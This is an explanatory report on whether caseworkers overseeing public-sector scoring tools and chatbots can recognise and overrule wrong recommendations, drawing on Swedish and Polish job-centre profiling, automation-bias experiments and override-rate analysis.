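# Whether caseworkers who oversee automated systems keep the competence to overrule them

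## What it takes for a caseworker to overrule an automated recommendation

Public agencies in many countries use software to score, sort or summarise individual cases, for example to identify jobseekers who should get extra help, benefit claims that look suspicious or migrants to detain. Often the software produces a *recommendation* (a score, a category, a match, a proposed decision or a summary) and a *caseworker* decides. A caseworker here is any official who decides an individual case or prepares the decision, including police and immigration officers. Agencies rely on caseworkers to catch the system's mistakes, and lawmakers have written this expectation into law, most prominently in the EU's AI Act. For this to work, caseworkers must be able to recognise a bad recommendation, act on what they recognise, and keep that ability through years of working with the system.

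### A category that does not fit

Since 2020 Sweden's Public Employment Service has used a statistical tool to help decide who gets a place on Prepare and Match, a programme in which private firms coach jobseekers. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, describe the first version, which ran until April 2023. A neural network, which the agency trained on 1.1 million past profiles, estimated a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. The software combined that estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and showed the adviser one of three results: too near the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market and in need of more intensive help.

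Suppose an adviser's screen shows "too near" for a man who has worked in warehouses for twenty years and has registered for full-time work. He tells the adviser that he can no longer lift anything, which nobody has entered in the system. Coaching towards a different kind of job seems to be what he needs.

To change the result, the adviser first has to notice that something is wrong. The back injury has to come up, and the adviser, having already read "too near", has to recognize that it matters. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who see a system's output first tend to notice information that agrees with it.

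She then has to know enough about the work and the tool to judge whether the mismatch matters. For example, she needs to know how former warehouse workers with bad backs fare in her town. The agency told her little about the tool. Advisers saw the category and a ranking of ten factors, but not the estimated chance of finding a job. As Berman and colleagues note, two long-term unemployed people with estimated chances of 5 and 45 percent could both be placed in "too far away", though the second is very close to the threshold. The agency also didn't show advisers that the tool was right 68 percent of the time overall and 56 percent of the time for young people. Near the thresholds, the tool sometimes flipped the result at random so that the programme's effects could be studied. Some staff called the tool a "black box", which seems fair.

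She also needs time and a way to check. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied the same tool in 2022 and describes a useful option advisers had, which was to correct the inputs and run it again. If entering the man's new limitations changes the category, the adviser's final decision agrees with the new recommendation, so a count of disagreements could leave out her correction.

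If the category does not change, the caseworker needs the authority to depart from it. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*, a page for jobseekers, describes a comprehensive assessment by an employment officer in which the tool is one component. Guidelines under the first version told advisers primarily to follow the tool. According to Rambjer, an adviser needed a committee's approval to overrule the tool and move this man into the coaching programme, but could overrule it at her own discretion to send him to more intensive support. An adviser who wanted to take someone out of the programme had to record a reason.

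Last, overruling a recommendation must not be too burdensome for the caseworker. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a recommendation may let it stand when they doubt they can justify the change. The campaign group Privacy International found that officials using a British immigration tool had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The Home Office says, in an account recorded by the UK's information regulator, the ICO, that staff may accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for either. These accounts can both be true, since officials without targets still have more to write when they disagree.

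Software can also get in the way of explaining a decision. In *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings in the design*, Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman objected to a case system that made officers pick one of eight preset reasons when removing someone from the jobseekers' register. Officers could add free text, but they could not write the whole justification themselves.

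Sterz and colleagues reduce requirements like these to four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power (an action that makes a difference), epistemic access (knowing what is going on and what to do), self-control (including the capacity to stay attentive) and fitting intentions (wanting to prevent the harm). In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that, at its core, oversight requires understanding that action is needed and having the control to take it. The four-part scheme treats fear of the consequences as a matter of intentions, which doesn't quite fit. An adviser who dreads the committee may still want to help the man, but her employer has made it risky for her to act on that intention.

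### Three failures with the same record

If the adviser leaves "too near" in place, the file shows only an accepted recommendation. She may have been unable to tell that it was wrong, may not have looked, or may have known and not dared to say so.

An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that officials override. Neither term implies that the official was right. A *corrective override* is an override of a wrong recommendation. Very few overrides, as reported for a Polish system for profiling the unemployed, could reflect any of the three failures or a system that seldom errs.

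A caseworker who cannot tell whether a recommendation is wrong may never have learned the work, or may lack information that skill cannot replace. *Deskilling* refers only to losing the ability to do or judge the work unaided because the system now does it. The natural way to check for it is to measure *unaided performance*, or how well the person decides cases without seeing the system's output.

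A caseworker who can judge cases well unaided may still fail to check the system's recommendations. *Complacency* means checking a system less because it usually seems to work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A full caseload creates such competing tasks. When a system is usually right, spending less time checking it and more on other work can be sensible rather than lazy.

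*Automation bias* refers to the resulting mistakes: following a wrong recommendation, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. But the term poorly describes an official who sees the error and signs anyway. Her judgement is fine, so training it further would do nothing about the committee. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, likewise distinguish the expert who has not followed the situation from the reviewer who defers and the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. Their list omits the frightened official, who may matter a good deal in a public agency.

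Two more terms help distinguish these cases. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The *override threshold* is how much doubt the person needs before overriding one. Three imaginary advisers each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong.

| Adviser | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 200) | Right recommendations overridden (of 800) | Override rate |
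|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| Björn | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Carin | 17 | 1 | 1.8% |

Anna and Carin are equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, although Carin overrides so much less often that she looks like a rubber stamp. Björn overrides as often as Anna but does no better than someone picking files at random. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of judgement, measures this ability as sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong recommendations a person overrides, F is the share of right ones they override, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Anna and Carin both score about 1.7, and Björn scores zero. Carin needs much more doubt than Anna before she overrides, perhaps because she has more to lose by doing so.

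The table depends on knowing which 200 recommendations were wrong. In live work, often nobody knows, so researchers use *seeded cases*, which are test files with a known right answer and, often, a deliberately wrong recommendation.

### What the systems put in front of people

Catching an error takes different work with different kinds of output.

A **risk score** is a number or band that estimates how likely an event is, such as a missed court date or harm to a child. A single case can rarely prove a score wrong, because a 20 percent risk is consistent with the event either happening or not.

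A **category** sorts people into groups with different treatment, as the Swedish tool does. It usually hides a score and a cut-off.

A **face match** pairs an image, such as one from a shop camera, with a photograph in a database. The officer has to decide whether the two show the same person, which is a question with a factual answer.

A **detain-or-release recommendation** is a proposed decision about a defendant awaiting trial or a migrant facing removal. It combines a prediction with a policy about how much risk is acceptable, and an official may disagree with either.

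A **written summary** condenses an interview or a case file, now usually with a language model. It may not recommend a decision, so there may be no button for disagreeing with it. The official overrides a summary by basing her decision on facts that it left out or misstated. To find those facts, she generally has to go back to the original, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

### Bainbridge's argument

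The idea that automation erodes the ability to supervise it comes from industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where machines ran the process and an operator stood by for emergencies. To take over, the operator needs manual skill and a working knowledge of how the plant behaves. Manual skill fades without use, and knowledge is easier to recall with frequent use and develops only when people act on it and see the results. Automation removes that daily practice, yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

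Automation's effect on operators' skills goes unnoticed at first, because the first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge describes the new systems as "riding on their skills", which later operators will not have.

Her second point was that designers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. She called this "an impossible task". Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She proposed that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, if that is not possible, practise on simulators. She concluded that the most successful systems, where people rarely step in, may need the most spending on training.

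Gan and Gan have since modelled this argument mathematically. In their model, an organisation knows that skill fades and chooses how much practice to pay for. The central condition is ∂²m/∂K∂G > 0, where m is the chance of missing an error while the automated checker works, K is human skill and G is the checker's precision. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of skill reduces misses, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, a more informative checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. When it first fails, the staff detect 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent in an organisation with a less informative checker. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real staff, but they show that skill can decline without carelessness, even when a manager foresees the loss and weighs it against the benefits.

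The part of this argument about knowledge carries over to casework rather well, though the parts about manual skill and watching a dial for a rare alarm do not. People learn to judge how far someone is from a job by making the judgement and finding out what happened. Swedish advisers used to make that judgement themselves, and now the tool makes a first version for them. Advisers who joined before 2020 can draw on the older practice, but later recruits may have judged few cases that the tool had not already categorised. Whether advisers actually lose skill or fail to gain it is an empirical question, and the argument only gives a reason to investigate it.

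The "impossible task" applies less well here, because the adviser has evidence that the tool does not have. The inputs that the Swedish Public Employment Service lists include age, education, municipality and a disability code, but nothing from the adviser's conversation with the jobseeker. That conversation may not add much, however. Berman and colleagues report that when the agency added advisers' assessments of jobseekers' motivation, social competence and work competence to a simpler statistical model, its predictions did not improve. But this tested average performance, so the result could have been the same even if the conversation was decisive in a few cases like the warehouse worker's.

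### Why casework is not aviation

Much of the research on people supervising machines concerns pilots. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot soon sees whether the correction worked. Everyone agrees that the aircraft should land safely, and the pilot shares the risk of a crash.

At the job centre, the right answer is open to dispute. Rambjer points out that the Swedish agency has two goals, helping those at greatest risk of long unemployment and raising employment overall, which can mean helping different people. Someone with poor prospects may gain nothing from coaching, while someone with middling prospects may gain a lot. Even a perfect forecast of who will stay unemployed would not settle which of them to help.

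An agency's budget also affects what its tool recommends. Berman and colleagues calculate that a rule treating every jobseeker as in need of support would have been "accurate" 82 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the tool, since most people do not find work within six months. The agency did not use such a rule because it had a limited number of places. It also moved the cut-offs, so someone 200 days into unemployment could not get a recommendation for coaching on 7 September 2022 but could on 8 September. Whether an adviser's override on 7 September would have been corrective depends on whether "wrong" means a bad forecast, a bad use of the programme or a breach of the agency's rationing. Researchers who count corrective overrides have to choose one of these definitions.

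Advisers also get poor feedback. Swedish jobseekers have no personal adviser, and the six-monthly review goes to whoever has the slot, so the adviser who sent the warehouse worker off to search alone will probably never hear how it went. She couldn't reliably find out from the registers either. Rambjer reports that when the agency checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 percent contained notes of a job or full-time studies that were missing from the registers. No file records what would have happened under the other decision. On Bainbridge's account of how working knowledge develops, this job is a bad place to acquire it, with or without a tool.

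Complaints might fill part of the gap, but the people harmed by errors have little information on which to base them. Swedish jobseekers received a decision letter with four factors and a standard text that advisers were told not to alter. The letter did not mention the estimated chance of a job or the cut-off, so jobseekers had little to argue with. Migrants in the UK may have even less. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, a summary of its formal complaint of August 2025, alleges that migrants cannot challenge two such tools because the Home Office does not adequately inform them about the tools. This is a campaigner's allegation, not a regulator's finding. If it is right, an official who wrongly accepts one of those recommendations is unlikely to hear about it from the person it harmed.

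## Controlled experiments with officials who receive automated advice

A controlled experiment can include two things that the job centre lacks: a known right answer and a comparison group that handles the same case without advice. The comparison group is as useful as the known answer, because someone who makes a wrong decision after reading a wrong recommendation might have got it wrong anyway. The largest experiment with civil servants has neither feature, and the one experiment that has both tested staff of non-profit organisations.

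### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc 2022) reports three survey experiments run in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had. All read that the score was 95 percent accurate.

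The teacher with the lowest score never had the most negative written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The researchers took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who was fired over an algorithmic score despite her good record. They counted participants as following the score if they dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

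| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people followed the algorithm more readily than the consultants. Citizens treated the two alike, and civil servants followed the algorithm less. In all three studies, about 90% or more of participants overrode the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants.

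The second and third studies also tested whether people follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. For a random half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent followed the score against her, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a typical Dutch name. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.04). Among participants who had demonstrably read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5 against 7 percent, which could be chance. The pattern was no stronger when the advice came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants. Civil servants did the reverse, following the score against El Amrani in 5.0 percent of cases and against the teacher with the Dutch name in 8.3 percent.

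In January 2021, between the second and third studies, the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to flag benefit claims for manual checks. Officials singled out tens of thousands of families, often because of their ethnic background, and wrongly accused many of them of fraud. The civil servants took the survey a few weeks after the resignation. When asked for an example of an algorithm in government, a third of them named this case.

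Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal made civil servants more alert to both algorithms and discrimination. They have some evidence for the claim about algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants, a gap that chance could explain. The claim about discrimination is harder to establish because the civil servants differed from the citizens in more than the date of the survey. They had different occupations, and they belonged to a government-owned panel, where people may be keen to look unprejudiced. They also all saw the version of the task in which the lowest-scored teacher had the best written evaluation, which only some of the citizens saw.

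### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. They conclude that they found no automation bias, and by that definition they are right. The pooled results for citizens do not rule out a modest effect, because the interval for the odds ratio extends to 1.48, which would raise the share following the score from 10.5 percent to about 15 percent. But the tests would have detected a strong general deference to machines.

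The experiment can't show whether people follow *wrong* recommendations, because nobody knows which teacher deserved to go. If the score really was 95 percent accurate, the participants who overrode it may well have made the worse choice. The results are therefore evidence about the override threshold (people needed little doubt to set the score aside) but not about sensitivity. The same difficulty arises in law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that when the right outcome is itself unstable, as with competing ideas of fairness in hiring, it is much harder to tell whether automation bias has distorted an overseer's decision.

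The design also put the contrary evidence right next to the score, so a participant could see a "4" and a glowing evaluation in the same table. This was deliberate, since it forced a choice, but it meant that participants did not have to find the evidence themselves. The Swedish adviser was most likely to fail at that step, when she had to find out about the back injury.

### Food-benefit questions with a chatbot's answers

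Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment in which the questions had right answers. They recruited 125 people from non-profit organisations in California who help clients apply for food benefits and other programmes, and who had about four years of experience on average. The paper calls them caseworkers, but they do not decide claims, and the eligibility workers who make those decisions have more training in food benefits.

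The researchers used federal data on agencies' mistakes in food-benefit cases to write multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Two experts confirmed each answer. Each participant got 45 questions. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The suggestions came from real language models, but the researchers chose which participants saw a right one and which saw a wrong one, so the simulated chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent. Questions with wrong suggestions were in effect seeded cases, for which the researchers picked the most plausible errors they had.

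Without suggestions, participants answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. With the worst chatbots (53–73 percent accurate) they scored 57 percent, and with the best (96–100 percent) they scored 76 percent.

A more revealing comparison uses the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest. Participants got 38 percent of them right with no suggestion, 72.9 percent with a right suggestion and 18.5 percent with a wrong one. On the easy questions among them, a wrong suggestion cut the score from 75 to 29.7 percent. This drop is automation bias, and it is hard to attribute to ignorance because most people in the control group could answer those questions and the researchers had assigned participants to groups at random.

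### How accurate the chatbot has to be

These figures make it possible to work out when the chatbot starts to help. Let *u* be the share of questions that people get right unaided, *r* the share with a right suggestion and *w* the share with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right a fraction *a* of the time, people who use it will score *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w* on average. This equals *u* when

*a* = (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

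For the 35 questions, that is (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36 percent. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each level of difficulty.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy at which the chatbot starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
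| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The better people are at the work, the more accurate a chatbot has to be to help them. Almost any chatbot would help on hard questions, because people mostly got those wrong without one, but a chatbot that is right three times out of four would lower their accuracy on easy questions.

The calculation assumes that a chatbot's overall quality doesn't affect how people treat a given suggestion. This seems to hold, as Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people agreed with good and bad chatbots. The 81 percent figure is less certain because it rests on four questions, and the researchers labelled questions as easy when the control group did well on them. The control group will have done well on some of those questions by luck, which inflates the unaided score and therefore the break-even point. For the test as a whole,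 the line that the researchers fitted across all accuracy levels crosses the control group's score at about 48 percent accuracy, slightly below that of the worst chatbot they tried.

For comparison, a real chatbot that the company Nava built for this kind of work got 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions right, and 76 percent when the researchers rewrote them as open questions. That is comfortably above break-even on average. But an overall accuracy figure does not show how often the chatbot gets the questions staff already know wrong, so we can't tell whether it is above break-even on those.

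### People who reject good advice

Participants also turned down a lot of correct suggestions. On the 35 questions, 27.1 percent of answers were wrong even though the suggestion on the screen was right. People rescued only 18.5 percent of the answers when the suggestion was wrong. (They may have distrusted some other wrong suggestions and then picked a different wrong option, so this understates how often they noticed a problem.)

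As a result, people with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone would have done. In the low-accuracy group, the chatbots were right 63 percent of the time on average and the people using them 57 percent. The figures were 87 and 73 percent in the middle group, and 98 and 76 percent in the top group. Gosciak and colleagues call the gap in the top group an "AI underreliance plateau" and regard it as a much bigger problem than people following wrong suggestions. Judged by the number of errors, they are right about accurate chatbots, which give few wrong suggestions to follow. An agency might still care more about the errors that come from following wrong suggestions if, for example, they lead eligible families not to apply.

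Both failures seem to arise because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. The best predictor of whether someone would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. In signal detection terms, participants had different thresholds for overriding the chatbot and stuck to them, but had little sensitivity to whether a suggestion was correct. Telling such people to trust the chatbot more would raise their scores when it is accurate and lower them when it is not.

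### Monitors who corrected the wrong cases

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) showed, with 292 participants in Zurich, that more intervention doesn't help if people can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 24, so this is evidence about the task of monitoring and not about officials. Each predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a maths test, using a profile of nine facts such as family background and favourite subject. They received recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, matched for accuracy. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

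The monitors adjusted 63 percent of the recommendations, and they adjusted the model's about as often as the other person's, though by smaller amounts. But their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could change nothing. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 points off, as large errors. Monitors adjusted 60 percent of these and 64 percent of the rest, and when they did adjust, they made smaller changes to the large errors. If the large errors count as the wrong recommendations, the monitors' sensitivity is about −0.1, slightly worse than choosing at random which recommendations to adjust.

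The monitors had very little to go on, so this result doesn't necessarily reflect carelessness. They saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. The model makes its largest errors on students whose results don't match their profiles, and someone who reads only the profile will tend to make the same mistakes. The Swedish adviser with the warehouse worker in front of her is better placed to find errors, provided she asks questions. The experiment does show that monitors can have an override rate of 63 percent and no skill at finding errors.

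The design of the screen may matter too. In Zurich the recommendation was already filled in. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a real tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. It goes further than the Zurich screen by giving officials one button to validate its assessment and another to modify it, without requiring them to state their own judgement first. The paper suggests that the system's assessment then acts as an anchor.

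The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied unfair advice rather than inaccurate advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one. The participants were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, according to a summary from the EU Policy Lab (2025). An earlier summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both findings can be true, since people who mostly ignore both systems can also follow both equally often. The advice still had some effect, as the fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions. But the participants did not overrule the biased system more often than the fair one, as human overseers are meant to do.

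### Expertise, instructions and warnings

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that neither expertise nor instruction gets rid of automation bias. Much of the research they drew on came from aviation, where people work with reliable automation every day. The later experiments support a narrower version of their conclusion.

Among the people who saw the chatbot's suggestions, years in the job made no measurable difference. Knowing the answer to the particular question helped somewhat, since people resisted wrong suggestions more often on easy questions (29.7 percent) than on hard ones (13.2 percent). Without a chatbot, 75 percent of answers were correct, but far fewer were correct when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong. Expertise may help more when it brings extra information, such as what an official learns from meeting the claimant, but none of these experiments tested that.

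The Zurich monitors were told from the start that the recommendations were off by 15 to 20 points on average, and their changes still made the recommendations worse. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found little evidence that warnings about a system's limits work, and they worry that warnings could also discourage people from following accurate suggestions. Civil servants followed the algorithm less after the Dutch scandal, which was in a way the strongest warning anyone has tested. But a general warning like this makes people more willing to override good and bad advice alike. Carin, the imaginary adviser who rarely overrides, would override more often without getting any better at choosing which cases to override.

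Alon-Barkat and Busuioc offer a different explanation for why they did not find the deference that aviation researchers had found. Pilots had learned to trust their systems through long use. Most of the Dutch citizens were unfamiliar with algorithms in government, and many of the civil servants knew about them from the benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow as officials work with systems that usually perform well. If so, a survey of people without that experience would not detect it.

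### Half an hour with invented files

All of these experiments were short, so participants had little time to become complacent. The Dutch participants made one decision, the Zurich students made 20 predictions, and the Californians answered 45 questions at a median of about 37 seconds each, or roughly half an hour in total.

The experiments probably make people look like better overseers than they would be at work. The files were invented or stripped down so that everything a participant needed fitted on one screen, whereas in an agency the decisive fact may be deep in a long file or not in any file. The participants also had no caseload competing for their attention, and even then 37 percent of the Californians failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

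In other respects, the experiments may understate how well officials catch errors. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, although 45 percent of them normally use Google more than once a day and many consult policy manuals. An official with time to check a rule could catch errors that these participants had to guess at. Officials may also take more care when the decisions are real. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues randomly varied which of two scores admissions officers saw for 19,545 real college applicants, and the choice of score barely affected whom the officers admitted.

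The participants in these experiments also had no supervisor. They could override the school board's score with one click, without persuading a committee or writing down a reason, and they would never have to answer for a teacher who turned out badly. The override rate of about 90 percent therefore shows what people do when disagreeing has no consequences for them. In Zurich, the most a participant could lose by making a bad adjustment was a bonus of 15 Swiss francs.

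## Override rates in agency records

Agency records cover officials who, unlike the participants in the experiments, have real files, a full caseload and a supervisor. Case systems often log whether the official kept the recommendation, so an agency can work out its override rate with little effort. Ministries and journalists cite these rates when they argue about whether human oversight works, but the logs rarely show which recommendations were wrong.

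### Two offices with the same rate

Suppose two offices each use a tool for 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In each office, the tool is wrong in 100 cases and staff override 50 of its recommendations.

| Office | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 5% | 70 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 5% | 140 |

Office A's staff corrected 40 of the tool's errors and introduced 10 of their own. Office B's staff corrected 5 and introduced 45, so their clients would have been better off if they had accepted every recommendation. Like Björn, the imaginary adviser, Office B's staff were no better than chance at picking out errors, since one in ten of the tool's recommendations was wrong and so was one in ten of those they overrode.

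If the tool makes *E* errors and staff override *O* recommendations, of which *C* were wrong, the number of errors left is

(*E* − *C*) + (*O* − *C*) = *E* + *O* − 2*C*.

Staff improve on the tool only when *C* is more than half of *O*. An agency's override rate gives it *O* but not *C*. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad and assumes only two possible answers. With three categories, an official can override a wrong recommendation and still choose the wrong category.

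The override rate limits the share of a tool's errors that staff can have corrected, because each correction requires an override. If staff override 6 recommendations in 1,000 and the tool errs in 100, they have corrected at most 6 percent of its errors. So if separate evidence shows that the tool is often wrong, a very low override rate means that staff leave most of its errors uncorrected.

### How Polish job centres assigned profiles

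From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to put unemployed people into one of three profiles. Profile I was for people who supposedly needed little help. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training, work placements and subsidised jobs. Profile III, about a third of the total, was for those furthest from work and closed off most programmes. People could not appeal against their profile.

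The software scored the answers to 24 questions from 0 to 8 points each and added them up. A higher total supposedly meant that a person was harder to employ. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that more than 22 points put someone in Profile II and more than 59 in Profile III. Women received 1 point for their gender, people who registered mainly to get health insurance received 4, and those who thought the job centre should find them work received 7.

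Eight of the answers came from the register. A counsellor chose the other 16 from preset options during an interview, and the ministry advised counsellors not to show these options to interviewees. The software then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

To change the system's result, a counsellor had to type a justification, and she saw a green on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. The ministry's handbook, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska quote in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, allowed a change when a counsellor sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and "his answers". At least in this passage, the ministry presented the override as a protection against people who gamed the questions, and gave less encouragement to counsellors who thought the scoring itself was wrong.

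### What "fewer than 1 in 100" covers

Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to a ministry letter from 2015, and about half of the counsellors had never changed one. The 0.58 percent figure covers only the start of the tool's five years, though it is sometimes taken to describe the whole period. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) trace the matching acceptance rate of 99.4 percent to the first half-year, when almost a third of job centres did not change a single profile. The researchers think changes probably became more common later, though the rate stayed below 4 percent.

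Counsellors had especially little time for careful review in the first months, because they had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new arrivals. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people. Interviews in December of that year took an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and one short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. The pace eased little the next year, when 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less.

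Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low rate partly to the written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The researcher Jędrzej Niklas gives similar reasons in *Poland*, his account for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. A counsellor may therefore leave a wrong profile unchanged because she has 20 seconds per question and never notices the error, or because she notices it but fears her supervisor.

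A 2019 survey gives some idea of how common the second situation was. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues sampled 190 job centres, randomly picked one employee who did the profiling at each, and asked them what they did when the automatic result seemed wrong.

| When the result seemed wrong, the counsellor corrected it | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Usually | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
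| Usually not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of counsellors usually or always left in place a profile that they thought was wrong.

The same answers suggest, however, that the override rate was low mainly because counsellors rarely thought a profile was wrong, and less because of this reluctance. If "usually" means three times in four and "usually not" means one time in four, the average counsellor corrected a little under 60 percent of the profiles that seemed wrong to her. She would then have doubted about 7 percent of profiles at an override rate of 4 percent, and only about 1 percent at the early rate of 0.58 percent. Even if counsellors had corrected every profile they doubted, the override rate would have been no more than about 7 percent. These estimates are rough, since people may exaggerate how often they act on their doubts and the survey took place five years after the early figures.

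### Disagreement that never reached the log

One reason may be that counsellors had already shaped the result. The questionnaire asked what made it difficult for a person to take up work and offered 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record, so counsellors had to choose something else. One told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in Profile III, whatever the score.

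In the 2019 survey, 61 percent of counsellors said they heard answers that weren't on the list in at least half of their interviews, and 82 percent said they reworded the questions at least that often. Some answers depended on circumstances that the form did not allow for. For example, a man might be willing to commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being willing to commute.

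*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes that such workarounds help explain why staff who were critical of the tool seldom overrode it openly. A counsellor who chooses the answers with a profile in mind does not need to change the profile afterwards. The log records that she accepted the tool's recommendation, much as it would for a Swedish adviser who corrected the inputs and ran the tool again.

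Choosing the answers is a poor substitute for an open override. Unlike correcting an input, ticking "too much competition" for a homeless man makes the file less accurate. The next counsellor to open it will not learn that he is homeless. Anyone who audits the tool will not find out that the questionnaire had no place for his problem, because the record shows that the counsellor and the tool agreed.

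Staff also had a legal way to avoid overriding. The rules let job centres offer some Profile II services to people in Profile I when the case justified it. One manager, who called this "picking raisins", told staff to give training to motivated people in Profile I, because they were likely to find work and job centres with better results received money for bonuses. A counsellor who thought such a person needed training could arrange it without changing the profile.

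Both counsellors and some unemployed people had reasons to leave a Profile III assignment unchanged. Counsellors in one office saw people in Profile II up to once a week, but saw those in Profile III as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor, who had more than 200 people on her books, considered it "a big plus" that she did not have to look after those in Profile III. Moving someone out of it meant more work for her, even if nobody questioned the change. Some people wanted to be in Profile III because it let them keep their health insurance without having to look for work. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling assistance for the unemployed"), writes that the questionnaire began to circulate online and that some people gave the answers that would put them in that profile.

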